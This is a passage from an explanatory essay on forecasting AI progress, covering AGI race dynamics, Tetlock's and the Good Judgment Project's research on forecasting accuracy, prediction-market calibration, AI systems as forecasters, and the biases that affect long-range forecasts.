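Fisher and Severini argue that belief in inevitable AGI can help bring it about. A government or company that thinks AGI is certain to arrive will want to get it first, and its rivals will reason the same way. They take the idea from Vinge's 1993 essay and propose adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers described. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

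Belief that AGI is inevitable could plausibly drive a race, but companies could also race without it. Suppose a crash programme costs $10 billion, being first is worth $200 billion, and a company has an even chance of beating its rivals if AGI is within reach. The programme is worth the money if the chance that AGI is within reach is above 10%, since 0.1 × ½ × $200 billion = $10 billion. With a large enough prize, companies could therefore race even if they all doubted Kurzweil's curves and thought AGI unlikely.

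Believing that dangerous AI is inevitable weakens a company's case for holding back. If the company expects its rivals to continue without it, so that withdrawing would reduce the chance of a dangerous AI only from 90% to 89%, it will see little point in giving up the potential rewards. Withdrawing looks much better if it thinks rivals would follow its example and the chance would fall to 50%. An agreement that each side could check might change what companies expect their rivals to do, without changing anyone's view of when AGI is possible.

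Fisher and Severini hope that recognising how hard it is to be confident about AGI would give governments and companies more room to choose. It may do so for people who now think the outcome is fixed. But uncertainty can also make rivals more suspicious, because each may fear that another is closer to AGI than it admits. Competition also cannot produce a technology that is out of reach, however many companies believe in it.

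### Warnings, motives and forecasts that people heed

Some people forecast a disaster in the hope that their warning will help prevent it. Within two weeks of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the developers' warnings and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented these warnings as the assessment of experts in general, although the field is divided.

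Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called some of the people who give such warnings about AI "self-interested opportunists". He meant heads of companies who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and regulation could cost him money. Ahmed told Overthink that concern about AI-built weapons had drawn policymakers' energy away from more practical regulation. She also has a stake, because she works on the social and political problems that such regulation would address.

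Forecasters could all be right about one another's motives without settling how fast AI will improve. A forecaster's stake in a forecast is a reason to check it against other evidence. If a company would announce rapid progress whether or not it had made any, its announcement gives readers little information, but it may still be true. Anyone who ignored company leaders in 2025 would have done badly, because the leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of many forecasters with nothing to sell.

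Sceptical forecasts can also help cause the slow progress they predict. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. Funding cuts followed, which made slow progress in Britain more likely. Lighthill may have been right about the programs of his day, but the slow progress that followed was not an independent test of his view.

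A warning can turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2028 a 60% chance if development continues at full speed and a 10% chance if governments slow it down, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. The overall forecast should be 45% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1). If the forecaster publishes only the 60% and a slowdown works, the forecast will seem overconfident. Publishing only the 45% would hide how much the forecast depends on whether governments act.

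Publishing both conditional forecasts avoids this, because a judge can score only the one whose condition was met. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, because officials need to know how their decisions would change the outcome. But the forecaster has to define a slowdown in advance, for example as a year in which the computing power used to train the largest models does not grow. Without such a definition, a forecaster whose date passes can always claim the warning worked, as Dorothy Martin did when she said her group's light had prevented the flood.

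## Experiments on what makes groups forecast well

In the best-known study of political forecasting, famous experts were less accurate than obscure ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the study for about two decades and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend.

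An expert's style of reasoning predicted accuracy better than qualifications or politics did. Tetlock used labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. Hedgehogs were also more confident, and journalists like confident experts who tell a clear story. That could explain the link between fame and poor accuracy even if fame itself doesn't make experts less accurate.

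Kurzweil reasons like a hedgehog, deriving most of his forecasts from one law. But Tetlock was comparing averages, and a hedgehog whose one idea is right will beat most foxes. Since 2022, forecasters who trusted the trend in AI have often done better than those who balanced it against other considerations. Tetlock also found that when experts imagined detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to well over 100%, and foxes made larger errors than hedgehogs. Someone who reads a vivid scenario like AI 2027 could likewise overestimate its probability.

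### The Good Judgment experiments

Tetlock's research on experts was observational, so it could not show whether a hedgehog would improve by reasoning like a fox. He and Barbara Mellers were able to run experiments in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of their entry, the Good Judgment Project, which won both years.

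The volunteers forecast 199 political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could change their forecasts until a question closed, and the project paid them a flat fee regardless of accuracy. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to one of three kinds of training and one of three ways of working.

One group of volunteers had no training, a second spent about 45 minutes learning to build scenarios, and a third spent the same time learning about probability. The third group learned to look for comparable past events, average the available estimates, extend trends and beware of overconfidence. Within each group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams that discussed the questions online.

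Forecasters given probability training were the most accurate, followed by those given scenario training and then those given none. People who worked in teams were more accurate than people who only saw other people's forecasts, and those who worked alone were the least accurate. In the second year, the project dropped scenario training and put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, about the top 2%, into five elite teams of "superforecasters".

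Mellers and colleagues use a Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. The table shows half their second-year scores, so that always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25, as before.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
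| Team, probability training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle of the period when a question was open, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8%, teamwork lowered it by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The 8% improvement from training was small, but it came from 45 minutes of instruction and lasted for months. However, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week.

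Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. It is unclear how much of this accuracy came from putting them together, because the project chose them for their accuracy and had no comparable group of top performers working alone. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

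Their lead was not just luck, since their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as lucky scores would. The same was true a year later, according to *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015). *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which has data on 743 of the project's forecasters, found that the more accurate people tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and to update their forecasts more often.

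### Why averaging helps

The project also combined its volunteers' forecasts into one. Averaging works because of a simple identity. If n people give forecasts f₁ to fₙ with mean f̄, and the outcome is x (1 or 0), then

(f̄ − x)² = (1/n)Σ(fᵢ − x)² − (1/n)Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. Variance is never negative, so the average forecast is at least as accurate as the individual forecasts are on average.

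Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.117. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference between 0.117 and 0.09 is the variance of the three forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. The person who said 90% did better than the average, but nobody knew beforehand which forecaster would do best.

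If all three had copied the person who said 90%, their forecasts would not have varied, and averaging them would not have helped. Sharing a source has a similar effect. Suppose n people forecast the year of an event, each with a typical error of σ years, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). In the table, σ is ten years.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
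|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 years | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 years | 7.1 | 7.1 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. A survey of thousands of AI researchers who have all read about the same new models may therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than respondents.

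Mellers and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the better performance of people in teams contradicts the theorists who want forecasters to work independently. The scores above are for individuals, while the case for independence concerns the average forecast. If the three people in the example had compared numbers and all moved to 70%, their mean score would have improved from 0.117 to 0.09, even though nobody had learned anything about the event and the average forecast had not changed.

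But copying probably explains only a small part of the teams' advantage. In the first year, untrained people who could see others' forecasts scored 0.195 midway through a question, hardly better than the 0.20 of those who could not, while people in teams scored 0.165. Teams that exchanged more comments were also more accurate. Mellers and colleagues had given the teams extra instruction in weighing evidence and criticising one another, however, so the result describes groups taught to argue well.

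The project's best formula gave more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts, then pushed the weighted average towards 0 or 100%. That push can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the two had read the same article instead, 70% would be right and 84% would be overconfident. A close community makes this error when it treats its members' agreement as independent confirmation.

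### A million settled questions

In October 2026 the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues published a much larger test in PNAS. They analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subject areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Most of these platforms are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a 70% chance of the event.

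The forecasts were well calibrated overall. Gilead and colleagues write that events with a stated probability of p% happened about p% of the time (abstract quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*). But they found consistent errors in some of the most important areas. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections.

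Gilead quantified one of these errors in a Globes interview, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*. Security events that the markets priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Traders were better at predicting war than peace, and he suspects that their hopes for peace affected their judgement even with money at stake.

He also said that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, which have plenty of past results. A large error on the other questions barely changes the overall result. If four-fifths of the events priced at 75% happened exactly 75% of the time and the rest happened 63% of the time, the overall frequency would be 72.6%, which looks nearly perfect. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences between them.

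"Technology" covers much besides AI, such as hydrogen and carbon capture, where forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic. The overestimate for technology can therefore be consistent with the low forecasts of AI progress by surveys and panels.

An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded more boldly that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract says only that the platforms gave informative estimates. The milder wording is better supported. Forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, but calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. NEWSru.co.il reports that later forecasts were more accurate mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen.

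### Intervals that cannot all be right

Checking calibration on questions about the future of AI normally takes years, but the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence without waiting. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) describes asking readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked them to give each forecast as a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

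One question was what share of the other entrants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Readers who were unsure could have answered 0–100%, but the ranges they gave were so narrow and so far apart that at least half of them had to be wrong, whatever the correct answer was. For example, if five people say 50–80% and five say 85–99%, at most five can be right.

A calibrated group can miss badly on one question, because the same surprise may catch everyone. It should not miss badly on most questions, but Carlini found ranges that were too narrow throughout the survey. He noticed this both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought language models would never be useful. His readers were volunteers with nothing at stake, and some may have written down a likely range without thinking about what 90% means. But people who give dates for AGI in interviews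 have often thought no more carefully about their margins of error.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on short-range questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, by November 2025. The system did worse than the market price on a harder set drawn from busy prediction markets, but its forecasts and the market's together were more accurate than the market's alone. A weaker forecaster can improve a combined forecast if it makes different mistakes, as the averaging identity shows.

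Superforecasters and the best AI systems were still close in the spring of 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI 0.059. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result. But *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* also put professional forecasters ahead of individual AI systems as of May, and noted that many claims that AI had matched human forecasters came from tests on questions whose answers were already known.

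Some of the newest evidence comes from trading profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, a start-up founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If the prices had been fair, the chance of doing this by luck would have been at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000, so luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried. However, the profits may reflect speed as well as judgement, and they come from contracts that settle soon.

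### Forecasts decades ahead

The Good Judgment questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A volunteer who answered fifty of them got feedback on all fifty within about a year. Someone who predicted in 2005 that the singularity would come in 2045 has to wait forty years to find out whether they were right. Gilead told Globes that accuracy falls as events get further away, and even his longest questions ran for years rather than decades. Forecasters can get some feedback sooner by predicting intermediate steps and publicly grading those predictions, as AI 2027 does.

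Probability training also depends on having past events to count. For one question in 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such clashes had occurred in about a fifth of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the halved scale, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66.

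The trained teams' results on the other questions show that they had still used the better method. The same check is not possible for a singularity, because there are no other questions of the same kind. If a singularity happens, sceptics who relied sensibly on base rates will look worse than people who guessed that it would, and if it does not, they will look better.

Long-range forecasts are also harder to word precisely. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Anyone judging it now has to decide how accurate weather forecasts must be to count as reliable. IARPA could write a precise question about Berlusconi because everyone knew what leaving office meant, but nobody in 1964 could be sure which measures of weather forecasts would matter later.

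Long deadlines can also mislead anyone who scores forecasts of AI. A question about whether something will happen by 2045 can resolve as yes at any time, but it cannot resolve as no until 2045. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 such events a 50% chance, with that chance spread evenly over twenty years. After five years, about 12 of the questions will have resolved as yes and none as no. A judge who counts only resolved questions will see that every event happened and wrongly conclude that the forecasters were too cautious.

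*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this bias in 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 35 of the events had happened before a deadline that had not yet passed when the data were collected, but including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The effect would be larger in a collection of mostly long-range questions about AI.

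This bias does not explain the low forecasts of AI test scores in the 2022 tournament, because those questions had fixed dates. It does affect the AI researchers' median date of 2054 for solving a famous mathematical problem. That forecast can already look too pessimistic, but if it is too optimistic, the error will not be clear for another 28 years.

The Good Judgment Project's finding about overconfidence probably does carry over to longer ranges. When its volunteers were 100% certain of an outcome in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. They would have scored better by always saying 50%. They were educated, knew that the project would score them, and were answering precise questions about the next few months. Someone who is certain about a singularity in 2045 is answering a vaguer question about a more distant date, with far less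 practice.
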